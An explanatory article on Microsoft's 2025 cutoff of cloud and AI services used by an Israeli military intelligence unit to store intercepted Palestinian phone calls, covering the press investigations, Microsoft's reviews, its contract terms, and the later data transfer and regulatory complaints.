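# Microsoft's September 2025 decision to disable services to an Israeli defense unit

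## What journalists reported about Unit 8200 and Microsoft's cloud

On 25 September 2025, Microsoft announced that it had disabled some of the cloud and AI services it sold to a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, the company's president, Brad Smith (2025), told employees that Microsoft does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. Seven weeks earlier, journalists had reported that Israeli military intelligence was keeping a vast archive of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Smith wrote that the company had since found evidence for parts of their account.

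The product at issue is Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Azure customers rent storage, computing power and AI services over the internet instead of buying and running their own machines. They buy sets of services through accounts called subscriptions. A large customer can hold hundreds of subscriptions, and Microsoft can disable one without affecting the others.

The customer is the Israel Ministry of Defense (IMOD). In a public statement on its business in Israel, Microsoft (2025) said it sells the ministry software, professional services, Azure cloud services, and Azure AI services that include language translation. The company described this as a standard commercial relationship, subject to the same terms of service as any other.

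Unit 8200 is the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, which intercepts communications. Its nearest American counterpart is the National Security Agency. Smith's memo mentions only "a unit" within IMOD, and Microsoft declined to tell the Associated Press whether Unit 8200 was involved, according to The New Arab's *Microsoft cuts Israeli access to products over Gaza surveillance* (2025). Journalists identified the unit as Unit 8200. Microsoft also faced internal pressure from No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign that current and former workers founded in 2024 to end the company's business with the Israeli military and government.

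### The system described in the Guardian investigation

On 6 August 2025, the Guardian published an investigation together with +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and Local Call, a news site in Hebrew. They based it on internal Microsoft documents leaked to the Guardian and interviews with 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence.

+972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* traces the project to Yossi Sariel, who in 2015 was an intelligence officer in the army's Central Command. That year Palestinians, many of them teenagers unknown to the security services, carried out a wave of stabbings. An officer who served under Sariel said Sariel's response was to start "tracking everyone, all the time". Unit 8200's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of people it had classed as suspects, but had far too little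 room for those of a whole population. Some in the unit doubted that the cloud was the right solution. One source said moving the data to Microsoft cost significantly more than buying servers and processors would have, and others disliked storing sensitive material abroad.

Sariel took command of the unit in 2021 and in November of that year met Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, at the company's headquarters near Seattle. According to the investigation, Nadella supported Sariel's plan for a customised and segregated area within Azure, called the partnership "critical" for Microsoft and committed resources to it. The unit told Microsoft it intended to move up to 70 percent of its data to Azure, including secret and top secret material. Internal Microsoft documents from 2023 put the expected revenue at hundreds of millions of dollars over five years.

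Microsoft disputes the significance of this meeting. A spokesperson told the journalists that Nadella attended for only ten minutes, that the unit wanted to assess Azure's security protections, and that the engagement was about defending Israel from cyberattacks. The New Arab's *Israel stored mass surveillance of Palestinians on Microsoft's European servers* (2025) reported that, according to the company, Nadella did not know what kind of data the unit would store. Microsoft also denied ever knowing that the unit was using its services to collect civilians' phone conversations.

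The evidence that Microsoft knew what the data contained is weaker than the evidence that the project existed. The New Arab's summary of the investigation mentions internal records suggesting that Microsoft knew the data would include raw intelligence. But raw intelligence can be many things, and the documents summarising the 2021 meeting do not mention Palestinians. For the claim that Microsoft knew about the calls, the journalists relied on an intelligence source who described dealings with executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary. According to the source, the unit told those executives that its servers were full and that the files were audio, and the rest was easy to guess. The source also conceded that Microsoft's staff were not supposed to learn exactly what the material was. If the source is right, some managers in Israel had good reason to suspect the purpose, but that does not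 show that Nadella did.

By early 2022, engineers from Microsoft and the unit were in daily contact, building a version of the service that the unit could use from inside its own bases. Some of the Microsoft engineers were veterans of Unit 8200. The system began operating that year. Most of the Israeli military data that the journalists could trace was stored in the Netherlands, with smaller portions in Ireland and Israel. The unit went ahead although officials in Israel's Justice Ministry saw a danger in storing data abroad. In a 2022 legal opinion, they noted that France and Germany required corporations to check their supply chains for human rights violations, that the Netherlands was preparing a similar law, and that such laws could lead to orders restricting services to Israel.

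Officers could play back the stored calls and analyse them. The archive's main advantage over older methods was access to past calls. Tapping a suspect's phone produces recordings only from the day the suspicion began, but with everyone's calls already in storage, an officer could go back to conversations that a person had held before anyone took an interest in them. Berger (2025), in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, places the programme in a longer history of bulk collection by the unit, and notes that Sariel resigned in September 2024 over the intelligence failures surrounding the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, which the archive had not prevented.

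Three Israeli intelligence sources told the journalists that the unit's cloud archive of recordings had helped in planning lethal airstrikes in Gaza over the previous two years. They also said it was often a basis for arrests and other operations in the West Bank. An officer who had recently served there said that when the army wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason, the archive "is where they find the excuse". Several sources defended the project and said it had saved Israeli lives by exposing planned attacks. These accounts are compatible, since officers can use an archive of everyone's conversations to find both attackers and pretexts for arrests.

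The Israeli military replied that it works with civilian companies under "legally supervised agreements" and in accordance with international law. After publication, it sent a second statement denying that Microsoft was working with it, or ever had, on "the storage or processing of data". This denial seems inconsistent with Microsoft's list of what it sells to Israel's defense ministry, which includes cloud services and translation.

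### How much data

Press accounts contain several storage figures that are easy to mix up. The figure for the intercepted calls, up to 8,000 terabytes, comes from the Guardian's September reporting, which Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* relayed. It refers to data held at a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands until its hasty removal after the August article.

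According to the leaked documents cited in the August article, Microsoft was storing 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands by July 2025. This larger figure covers military data of every kind, and +972 Magazine says it could not tell how much belonged to Unit 8200, because dozens of army units buy cloud services from Microsoft.

The Associated Press had earlier reported that the Israeli military stored 13.6 petabytes, or 13,600 terabytes, on Microsoft servers in July 2024, without a breakdown by country or by unit. Because this total and the Dutch figure for the following year cover different holdings, they can't be compared to determine whether the military was storing less by 2025.

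If the 8,000 terabytes consisted entirely of speech recorded at 64 kilobits a second, the standard rate for digital telephone audio, the archive would hold about 278 million hours. The real number depends on how the unit encoded its files, which is not publicly known. +972 Magazine equated 11,500 terabytes with roughly 200 million hours, which implies about 128 kilobits a second. At that rate, the 8,000 terabytes would hold about 139 million hours.

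The phrase "a million calls an hour" was a slogan inside the unit, and sources used it to convey the project's ambition. Nobody has published a measurement showing that the system ever took in calls at that rate, which would amount to 24 million a day. Berger mentions only a system reportedly designed to analyze "millions" of calls a day.

### The Associated Press investigation

The Associated Press connected Azure with intercepted Palestinian calls before the Guardian did, in a February 2025 investigation of the Israeli military's use of commercial AI. Its reporters interviewed six current and former members of the Israeli army and 14 current and former employees of Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, and reviewed internal company data. One Israeli intelligence officer who works with the systems told them that the military used Azure to compile material from mass surveillance, including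 phone calls and text messages, which it then transcribed and translated. Analysts could check the results against the military's own targeting systems.

Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025), in *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, reported that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology in March 2024 was nearly 200 times higher than before the week leading up to 7 October 2023. The military bought models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, through Azure. Its use of Microsoft's computer servers grew far less, by almost two-thirds in the first two months of the war.

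The 64-fold growth in AI use cited in other accounts comes from +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft*, published in January 2025 and based on commercial records from the Defense Ministry and files from Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary. In those records, the army's monthly consumption of Azure AI services rose sevenfold in October 2023 compared with the month before the war, and by March 2024 it was 64 times the pre-war level.

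The two multiples end in the same month but start from different baselines, and the reporters drew them from different sets of records. Neither article gives the underlying quantities, so readers cannot convert one multiple into the other. Both baselines may also be low, since the army had begun buying OpenAI's GPT-4 model only in August 2023. The evidence for a steep rise is strong, but readers can infer little from "200 times" alone about how much AI the military was using.

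The records show that translation made up about half of the Israeli military's average monthly AI consumption in the first year of the war, and GPT-4 about a quarter. The military also bought speech-to-text and document analysis services. Making a large collection of Arabic recordings searchable would require tools like these, but a military has many other uses for them, and the records do not specify how each unit used what it bought. +972 Magazine also reported that about a third of the purchases were for "air-gapped" systems, which have no connection to the internet or other public networks. Its reporters took this as a sign of combat or intelligence work. That inference is reasonable, and two sources in Unit 8200 separately confirmed that the Military Intelligence Directorate bought Azure storage and AI services for gathering intelligence.

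The longer version of the Associated Press report also gives the most direct documentary link between Azure and the unit. The military's agreements with Microsoft included at least 635 subscriptions, listed under divisions, units, bases or project code words, and reporters saw "8200" among the names. About two weeks after the Hamas attack, Microsoft received a support request flagged as coming from "Glilot – 8200", the base that houses the unit, to postpone planned maintenance for the rest of the year because an outage could affect "life-saving systems".

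An intelligence officer told the reporters about a machine translation error. The same Arabic word means both "payment" and the grip on the launch tube of a rocket-propelled grenade. A system once confused the two meanings, and the person checking the translation missed the mistake at first. The officer, who was there by chance, caught it. Otherwise, the officer said, people talking about payments could have ended up on target lists. The military says an Arabic-speaking officer has to review any translated conversation used to identify a target.

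### What the leaks and interviews can establish

Company documents are good evidence of a business relationship. Staff wrote them for their own purposes before there was a public dispute, and they contain dates, volumes and account names. In its August reply, Microsoft did not deny working with Unit 8200 but disputed the purpose of the work and what its leaders knew. The journalists therefore had fairly strong evidence that the relationship existed, and of roughly how much military data was in the Netherlands, even before Smith confirmed parts of their reporting.

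A storage record, however, shows the size of a file but not its contents. The claims that the data consisted of ordinary Palestinians' calls, and that it was used in airstrikes and arrests, depend on people who had worked with the system. Their anonymity is understandable, because many risked prosecution or their jobs, but it prevents readers from judging how close each person was to the events or what grievances they had. The claims are more credible because the officer who spoke to the Associated Press described much the same practice six months before the sources in the Guardian investigation did, although outsiders cannot rule out that some of the same people spoke to both.

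The evidence is weakest on whether a stored call led to a particular death or detention. Sources told the Associated Press that it is extremely hard to identify when an AI system has contributed to an error, because officers combine its output with so much other intelligence. The same difficulty applies to the archive of calls. Even if three sources are right that it helped in planning strikes, nobody outside the military could say which strikes. To find out, an investigator would need the unit's own targeting records, and probably the recordings as well.

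## What Microsoft's review found and what it switched off

Microsoft investigated the Israeli military's use of its technology twice in 2025. In May it reported finding nothing wrong, and in September it disabled some of the services it provided to Israel's Ministry of Defense. Microsoft does not open customers' files in such investigations, so it based both conclusions on its own records and, in May, also on interviews with its staff.

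### The May 2025 review

Microsoft opened its first inquiry after +972 Magazine and the Associated Press published their reports in January and February and employees then complained. It reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm, which it did not name, to gather more facts. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read company documents. In its statement of 15 May 2025, Microsoft reported "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or its AI technologies to target or harm people in Gaza. It also reported no evidence that IMOD had broken Microsoft's terms of service or AI code of conduct.

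Microsoft acknowledged two gaps in the review behind its finding of "no evidence". It cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, and it cannot see the Israeli government's cloud operations on other companies' platforms. Neither gap explains why the review missed the archive that journalists described in August, because that archive was in Azure, on Microsoft's own machines.

Part of the explanation may be that the reviewers did not read the right documents. The Guardian investigation drew on internal Microsoft files, so the company probably already had evidence of the project in May. *Microsoft Has a Due Diligence Problem*, a briefing written to win votes for a shareholder proposal on human rights checks, makes this point and adds that Microsoft never published the review's scope, methods or final report. The briefing also notes that in 2023 the law firm Foley Hoag, which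 Microsoft had hired to assess its sales to American police and immigration agencies, recommended that the company consider a similar assessment of its military customers. Microsoft has not publicly confirmed that it did one.

Some of the employees may also have withheld what they knew. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), attributes the May result partly to the fact that "those who knew most told the least". Microsoft has not published any such finding, but *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reported concern at a senior level that some employees of the Israeli subsidiary had not been fully open with headquarters about what they knew.

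### How the Covington review worked

On 15 August 2025, nine days after the Guardian investigation appeared, Microsoft opened a second review. It hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct the review with technical help from a consulting firm, and promised to make the factual findings public once the work was complete.

The new question was narrower than the one in May. Covington was to examine whether the Israeli military was using Azure to store phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. The same press reports alleged that officers had used those calls to plan airstrikes, but Microsoft did not announce that it was reopening its conclusion about harm. The shareholder briefing argues that if the company had been wrong about compliance with its terms, it also had reason to look again at whether its technology had harmed civilians.

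The briefing also questions the choice of firm. Smith was once a partner at Covington, which Microsoft had previously hired to investigate AnyVision, an Israeli facial recognition company in which Microsoft had invested. That investigation found that AnyVision's technology had not been used for mass surveillance, but Microsoft sold its stake anyway. Microsoft says it chose Covington for its experience with independent investigations and human rights. The 2025 review produced a result that embarrassed Microsoft, which is some evidence of independence, but outsiders cannot tell whether another firm would have found more.

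According to Smith, the reviewers worked from financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, among other business records. Like the leaked figures, the consumption figures in these records covered quantities and services, not the contents of files. An engineer might have described the files to a colleague in an email, but Smith did not say whether the reviewers found any such message.

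Microsoft defends its rule against opening customers' files on privacy grounds. Governments and companies keep confidential material in Azure because they trust Microsoft not to look at it, and a provider that opened their files after a newspaper allegation would give them all a reason to leave. The shareholder briefing argues in response that the rule is a choice that limits Microsoft's ability to detect abuses by its riskiest customers. Both points seem right, and a ban on storing certain kinds of data is hard to enforce without ever looking at the data.

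But the rule may have hindered the second review less than its critics suppose. The Guardian's sources said the unit moved the calls out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of publication. If so, much of the archive had probably left that data centre before Covington started work. The earlier reviewers, working in the spring, could have found it there.

### The memo of 25 September

In his memo to employees, Smith cited two principles. The first was to refuse to provide technology for mass surveillance, which he wrote Microsoft had done in every country for more than two decades. The second was to respect customers' privacy.

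Smith wrote in the memo that the review had found evidence supporting "elements of The Guardian's reporting", including information about IMOD's consumption of Azure storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. He did not specify which other elements, if any, the review supported. Neither the storage nor the use of AI services would by itself prove mass surveillance, so Microsoft must have relied on records Smith did not describe, the journalists' account of what the storage contained, or both. Smith thanked the Guardian for its reporting and explained that the newspaper's sources outside Microsoft had information the company could not access because of Microsoft's privacy commitments.

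Microsoft then told IMOD that it would "cease and disable" specified subscriptions and their services, including specific cloud storage and AI products. Smith added that the decision did not affect the company's work protecting the cybersecurity of Israel and other Middle Eastern countries, including under the Abraham Accords, which normalised relations between Israel and several Arab states from 2020.

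Smith did not name the unit, list the disabled services or give the number of subscriptions. The memo contains no finding about targeting, and Smith neither repeated nor withdrew the May statement that there was no evidence of harm. He wrote that Microsoft was taking steps "to ensure compliance" with its terms of service, but did not explicitly say that the ministry had broken them.

The claim of a violation comes from the Guardian's sources. Its report, reprinted in the Irish Examiner as *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, cites people familiar with the situation who said Microsoft had told Israeli officials late the previous week that Unit 8200 had violated the terms by storing the surveillance data in Azure. This is plausible, since it is hard to see why else Microsoft would have cut off a large customer. But some later accounts presented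 the claim as a public statement by the company. Halverson wrote in *Pressured on Israel work, Microsoft asks employees to flag violations* that Microsoft had cited violations of its terms when it disabled the services, but the memo does not cite any.

Some reports also overstated how much Microsoft switched off. *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure*, in the Israeli business daily Globes, implied a complete ban in its headline, although the article referred to "several accounts". In May 2026, Globes wrote that Microsoft had terminated its usage agreement with the unit. Microsoft's own wording shows only that the unit lost particular subscriptions. Nobody outside the two parties knows how many of the at least 635 subscriptions counted by the Associated Press belonged to Unit 8200, or how many of the unit's subscriptions remained active. Halverson also reported that Microsoft said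 in September it was not cutting off any Israeli customer outside the unit.

### What the terms of service prohibit

Microsoft has said repeatedly that its standard terms ban mass surveillance of civilians. The ban is less explicit in the contract than this suggests.

The general rules are in the Acceptable Use Policy, which applies to every online service, including plain storage. In Microsoft's *For Online Services*, the policy prohibits customers from using a service in a way that breaks the law or "to violate the rights of others", but does not mention surveillance. The February 2025 version, which predates the dispute, began with the same two prohibitions. According to Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026), the company updated the policy "for clarity" on 15 June 2026, less than two weeks after it closed the inquiry, but it did not add the words "mass surveillance".

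So whether the prohibition covers stored phone calls depends on interpretation. Under international privacy standards, recording an entire population's conversations clearly violates people's rights. The Israeli military, however, maintains that its work with companies is lawful, and the policy does not specify whose law or which list of rights applies.

The rules for AI are stricter. Microsoft's AI code of conduct in force in mid-2025 bans unlawful surveillance, as well as "ongoing surveillance" or persistent tracking of a person through their personal data without valid consent. It requires human oversight wherever an application could seriously affect someone's rights or cause physical harm. Transcribing and translating people's calls without their consent would be hard to reconcile with these rules, whether or not Israeli law allowed it. The code also forbids using the AI services in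 any way that can harm individuals. Taken literally, that would rule out helping an army choose any target, even a lawful one. Microsoft has not explained how it applies this clause to military customers.

The contract may also help explain why the cutoff was so limited. Under the current policy, Microsoft can suspend a service after a violation, but "only to the extent reasonably necessary", and it normally has to give notice first. Microsoft disabled selected subscriptions after discussing the decision with the customer, which fits that procedure. It could still decline to renew a contract, or negotiate a broader exit, to end the relationship.

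Since May 2026, the terms have also provided for automated classifiers, programs that check the use of AI services for violations. These might detect a customer feeding intercepted calls into a translation service, but they would not detect audio files that a customer only stores.

### The departure of Microsoft Israel's head

In May 2026, Microsoft announced that Alon Haimovich, the general manager of its Israeli subsidiary for four years, would step down at the end of the month. Microsoft's *Israel Subsidiary Leadership Changes* credits Haimovich with strong growth and says he is leaving for "a new professional path" in technology and AI. It does not mention any inquiry.

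Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* gives a very different account, reporting that a team from Microsoft's global management had come to Israel several weeks earlier to examine the sales department that dealt with the Ministry of Defense. The investigators summoned Haimovich over a claim that local managers had not been fully transparent about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Several managers in the subsidiary's governance department also left. Microsoft put the Israeli business, which had previously reported to a regional office in Dubai, under its French subsidiary until it could appoint Haimovich's successor.

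Globes also reported that headquarters had examined how units other than Unit 8200 used Azure and had found more usage that it considered a violation of its terms. If this is correct, the problem was larger than Smith described in September. Microsoft declined to respond to the article and referred the newspaper to its announcement.

The two accounts can both be true, since companies rarely announce that an executive is leaving over an internal investigation. But the evidence for the Globes version comes mostly from unnamed sources, and later articles add little to it. Davies and Abraham cited local media when they wrote about the controversy in June, though they had their own sources for a related point, that the inquiry had examined whether some employees in Tel Aviv felt torn between their obligations to Microsoft and their support for the Israeli military after the attack of 7 October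 2023. IHRB praises Microsoft for deliberately removing executives, but the company has not confirmed that it did so.

### The June 2026 summary

Microsoft declared the inquiry complete on 4 June 2026 and published the five-page *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which it called a final update. Covington had finished its work after the September memo, and its factual findings "remain the same". The summary repeats that the evidence included Azure storage in the Netherlands and the use of AI services. As in September, Microsoft did not name Unit 8200.

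Microsoft gave IMOD's representatives a chance to show that their use of the disabled services had complied with the terms. This suggests that Microsoft considered the evidence strong enough to require an answer from the ministry, even though it had not seen the files. Microsoft did not disclose whether the ministry provided anything. When describing where the data went next, the company cited only press reports that IMOD apparently planned to move it to a competitor's cloud.

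A footnote describes limited emergency support that Microsoft gave the Israeli government, outside its normal commercial agreements, to help rescue hostages in the weeks after 7 October 2023. Microsoft approved some requests and refused others. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) lists this among the contents of the summary, but Microsoft had already disclosed it in May 2025. The footnote adds that the support was limited in time and in the services involved. Microsoft has not published which services it provided or what kinds of requests it refused.

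Critics said Microsoft had not kept its promise to publish the findings. The Decoder pointed out that nobody had examined the stored data and that the summary did not mention the departures in Israel. The workers' campaign No Azure for Apartheid said there was "no meaningful update" since September (HG, 2026, *No Azure for Apartheid call out Microsoft ‘sham’ investigation*). The campaign noted that Microsoft mentioned storage in the Netherlands but not in Ireland or Israel, where journalists had traced smaller amounts of military data. It also accused Microsoft of stalling, because the document's file name refers to a 2025 investigation. The summary does place the investigation in 2025, so Microsoft probably had the factual findings for at least five months before it published them. Covington spent some of that time on further work, as Microsoft had asked it to suggest improvements to the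 company's procedures.

Microsoft published its conclusion, the general type of evidence behind it and the action it took. But its summary omits how much data was involved, when the storage began, which AI services the unit used, and whether anyone at Microsoft knew what the files were. Covington's report remains unpublished, possibly in part because attorneys directed both of the 2025 reviews and companies can usually keep such work confidential under legal privilege.

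The day after the September memo, Human Rights Watch and five other organisations wrote to Microsoft to ask about the scope of its review. Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) called the cutoff "an important first step" but noted that Microsoft had never disclosed whether it had carried out heightened due diligence, the additional checks that United Nations principles expect of companies doing business in conflict zones. In June, Microsoft described its human rights programme in general terms and said it had found opportunities to strengthen its checks in such places, but it did not say whether it had made any heightened checks on its contracts with IMOD before the journalists wrote about them.

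### The five follow-up steps

The rest of the summary is about preventing a repetition. Microsoft committed itself to five steps:

1. Improve the review of national security contracts before signing them.
2. Re-examine how it oversees employees' security clearances in certain countries outside the United States.
3. Periodically review its acceptable use and national security policies, and how it applies them when a project or the political situation changes.
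4. Give employees more guidance on what customers may do with its products and on when to raise questions with their superiors.
5. Provide more ways for employees to report concerns.

The most concrete of these is a reporting channel called "Trusted Technology Review". Smith had announced it in November 2025 in a message that GeekWire, a technology news site, published in full. Employees can use it, anonymously or not, to report technology development or deployment that they believe violates company policy. Microsoft says its policy against retaliation applies and annual training will cover the channel from its 2027 financial year.

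The step on security clearances may matter more, because a Microsoft employee with an Israeli clearance may be legally barred from telling a manager in the United States what a customer is doing. Microsoft has promised clearer guidance for such employees and clearer communication with governments, but it has not explained what happens when a clearance conflicts with company policy.

A stricter review before signing could have caught the project early, since Unit 8200 told Microsoft in 2021 that it wanted to move secret material to Azure. But Microsoft will still not open a customer's files once a contract is running, so it will have to depend on an employee who knows what is in them and is willing to report it, or on another leak to the press.

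## What changed after the cutoff and what continued

The intercepted calls had reportedly been gone from Microsoft's Dutch data centre for about seven weeks when the company announced the cutoff. Unit 8200 therefore seems to have lost cloud storage and AI tools but kept the recordings. Microsoft continued to sell other services to Israel's Ministry of Defense, while the military reportedly shifted much of its cloud work to Amazon and Google.

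### The transfer in August 2025

The ministry allegedly began moving data out of Europe on 7 August 2025, the day after the Guardian investigation appeared and eight days before Microsoft opened the Covington review. Microsoft reportedly told Israeli officials of a violation only in the week before its 25 September announcement.

The date of 7 August comes from a complaint the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) filed in December 2025 with Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead EU privacy regulator for Microsoft. According to The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland alleging it facilitated mass processing* (2025), the complaint includes screengrabs from Microsoft's internal systems, supplied by whistleblowers. ICCL says the screengrabs show that Microsoft helped Israeli officials organise the transfer, in particular by greatly raising the ministry's storage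 quotas, which limit how much data can move in and out of an account at one time.

ICCL argues that the ministry could not have moved so much data so quickly without a higher quota. This is plausible, since copying 8,000 terabytes, the reported upper limit for the archive, between 7 and 15 August would require a continuous rate of about 93 gigabits a second. But customers ask for higher quotas for many ordinary reasons, and a record of the change would not by itself show whether the staff who approved it knew what the ministry was moving. ICCL's more serious accusation, that Microsoft effectively concealed evidence from European regulators, would need evidence of what they knew.

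Microsoft replied that customers own their data, that this customer chose to transfer it, and that the transfer "in no way impeded our investigation", according to AFP's *Microsoft faces complaint in EU over Israeli surveillance data* (2025). That is consistent with how Microsoft investigates, since its reviewers would not have opened the files wherever they were. But a European court or regulator might have demanded to see them, and that became much harder once the files had left the EU. The Irish commission said in December 2025 that it was assessing the complaint.

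The Dutch government had not examined the files either. On 23 September, two days before Microsoft's announcement, the economy minister told parliament that the ministry could not judge whether the calls were in the Netherlands. The minister explained in *Vragen van het lid Teunissen (PvdD) aan de Minister van Economische Zaken* (Tweede Kamer, 2025) that data centres do not have to report what kind of data they hold and that the ministry had no legal basis for inspecting it. Microsoft had told the ministry that it could not confirm whether it stored the calls. If the Guardian's sources are right, the company had already notified Israel of a violation by 23 September. But the ministry may have asked Microsoft weeks earlier, because the minister mentioned no Microsoft statement later than 15 August.

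Accounts differ on where the data went. According to the Guardian report in the Irish Examiner, intelligence sources said Unit 8200 planned to move it to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's questions. ICCL says the data went to Israel, while Microsoft says the customer ended up storing it with another provider, which Microsoft did not name. All three accounts could be true, because Amazon has data centres in Israel, but nobody has publicly confirmed that the archive is in one of them.

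### What Unit 8200 lost

Israeli officials played down the damage. Fabian reported in *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data* that, according to military officials, the unit had backed up its data beforehand and lost none of it. Berger cites Israeli press reports in which officials said there was "no damage to the operational capabilities of the IDF" (Israel Defense Forces).

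The army may have been preparing for some time. Ynet's *Microsoft’s ban of IDF Unit 8200 raises fears of growing tech boycott* describes a briefing held more than two months before the cutoff, before the Guardian investigation appeared. One senior cyber defence officer there answered "Of course" when asked whether the army was ready for American companies to stop supplying services during the war.

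A backup of recordings does not replace the software that searches, transcribes and translates them. Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* reported that the unit had lost Microsoft's large-scale processing and AI analysis tools. Analysts did not expect this to paralyse intelligence gathering, but the newspaper wrote that the analysis used to prepare strikes in Gaza could temporarily become less efficient. Ynet estimated that moving to a new provider, including adapting systems and training staff, could take months.

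The officials had reason to sound reassuring, and the newspapers made their forecasts within days of the announcement. Neither gave any measurement of how the unit's work had changed. The pace of airstrikes would be a poor measure, because Israel and Hamas agreed a ceasefire in October 2025, weeks after the cutoff. The decision probably caused the unit some inconvenience and expense, but left it with the archive and the option of analysing the data elsewhere.

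### What Microsoft still supplies

In its June 2026 summary, more than eight months after the cutoff, Microsoft still listed software, professional services, Azure and Azure AI among the products and services it provides to Israel's Ministry of Defense (IMOD). These included the kind of translation service that the military had reportedly used on intercepted calls. Other parts of the ministry could apparently still buy the products that Unit 8200 had lost.

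Five organisations, including Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, pressed Microsoft for a fuller account in Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud*. They asked, among other things, what business ties the company still had with Unit 8200, and requested a reply by 15 May 2026. They also named other units and systems that they said relied on Microsoft technology.

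| Service, unit or system | What it is or does | Evidence of Microsoft's involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Software and professional services | General IT products and support for IMOD | Confirmed by Microsoft |
| Azure and Azure AI | Storage, computing and AI, including translation | Confirmed by Microsoft |
| Cybersecurity work | Protects Israel's national cyberspace | Confirmed by Microsoft |
| Ofek 324 | Air force unit that manages databases of potential targets | Press reports cited in the letter |
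| Mamram | Central computing unit that runs the army's data centres | Press reports cited in the letter |
| Matspen | Develops command and control systems | Press reports cited in the letter |
| Sapir | Maintains military intelligence's technology | Press reports cited in the letter |
| Unit 81 | Develops surveillance and espionage equipment | Press reports cited in the letter |
| Rolling Stone | Manages the Palestinian population registry and movement | Asserted in the letter |
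| Al-Munaseq | App through which Palestinians apply for permits | Asserted in the letter, later supported by a whistleblower's documents |

Microsoft did not name any of these units or systems in its June summary. The press reports are also weaker evidence of continued use than of past use, since a unit that used Azure during the war may have stopped by 2026. At least one figure in the letter is imprecise. The letter attributes almost 75 percent of the ministry's total use of Microsoft services to translation and a large language model, but in the leaked records that +972 Magazine described, those shares refer only to AI services.

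The letter does show why the remaining contracts could matter. It quotes Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, Mamram's commander, who said in July 2024 that civilian cloud services provided "very significant operational effectiveness". The army had run out of computing and storage capacity when it began its ground invasion of Gaza in October 2023, and commercial providers allowed it to expand that capacity. Dembinsky was describing several companies' services, so it is unclear from the remark how much of the benefit came from Microsoft.

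On 7 December 2026, the evening before Microsoft's annual meeting, a coalition of legal groups sent the company a second warning about these contracts. They demanded an independent investigation of every Microsoft contract with the Israeli government that might be contributing to violations of international law, according to Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026). Covington had examined a much narrower question, the storage of phone calls.

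### The Dutch complaint about the permit app

The best evidence about a specific system concerns Al-Munaseq (Arabic for "the Coordinator"). The Israeli military body that administers civilian affairs in the occupied territories uses this app to manage permits for work, medical care, family visits and other travel. On the same day as the legal groups' warning, the campaign group Ekō and the Dutch human rights organisation The Rights Forum asked the Dutch Data Protection Authority to investigate Microsoft's role in the app. i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026) reported that a whistleblower inside Microsoft had supplied documents linking the app to the company's data centre in Middenmeer, where Unit 8200 reportedly kept its recordings.

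Permit holders must prove they have returned to the West Bank by sending a selfie with their phone's GPS on, according to Joop's *Israëlische apartheids-app voor Palestijnen draait op Nederlandse Microsoft-servers*. Amnesty International's Security Lab examined the whistleblower's material and found that Microsoft's Dutch cloud consistently processed requests for functions ranging from surveillance to authentication. Amnesty is not a neutral reviewer, because it had already signed the letter urging Microsoft to suspend business with the military. But a regulator with access to Microsoft's records can check where the servers are.

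The complaint makes less certain claims about what else the app can do. The groups cite a technical review that found the app's permissions could allow round-the-clock tracking and compared some of its capabilities to those of Pegasus, a spyware product. Federalna's *Grupe za ljudska prava optužuju Microsoft da omogućava izraelski nadzor Palestinaca* (2026) reported that the groups called these capabilities high-risk but did not claim to have proved that anyone was using them. The groups also believe one module is probably for facial recognition.

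A Microsoft spokesperson told Anadolu, the Turkish news agency whose report Federalna carried, that the company took the allegations seriously, would look into them and would answer regulators directly. The spokesperson said Microsoft does not monitor customers' workloads, for privacy reasons, but requires all customers to follow its terms. Microsoft had given much the same explanation for not knowing about the phone calls.

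ICCL's Irish complaint had already made a similar allegation, claiming that Azure hosted critical parts of the permit system, according to the Law Society Gazette's *ICCL files Gaza complaint against Microsoft* (2025). The Dutch complainants want the two regulators to cooperate. Under EU privacy law, regulators can fine a company up to 4 percent of its annual worldwide turnover for some violations. For Microsoft, that would be about $11 billion, based on its revenue in the 2025 financial year. The maximum is a poor guide to the likely penalty, but a regulator could also order changes to the processing, which would affect the app more directly.

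### The shift to Amazon and Google

In May 2026, Globes reported estimates that Israeli defence units had moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google in the preceding months. This left Microsoft mainly with simple applications such as desktop software. The defence ministry's contract with Microsoft was due for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly wanted to continue on a smaller scale.

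Globes did not say who made the estimates. The estimates are compatible with Microsoft's June statement that it still provided Azure and AI, because Microsoft listed types of service but not quantities. If Globes is right, the loss of business to competitors changed the relationship considerably more than the September decision did on its own, although the decision probably encouraged that shift.

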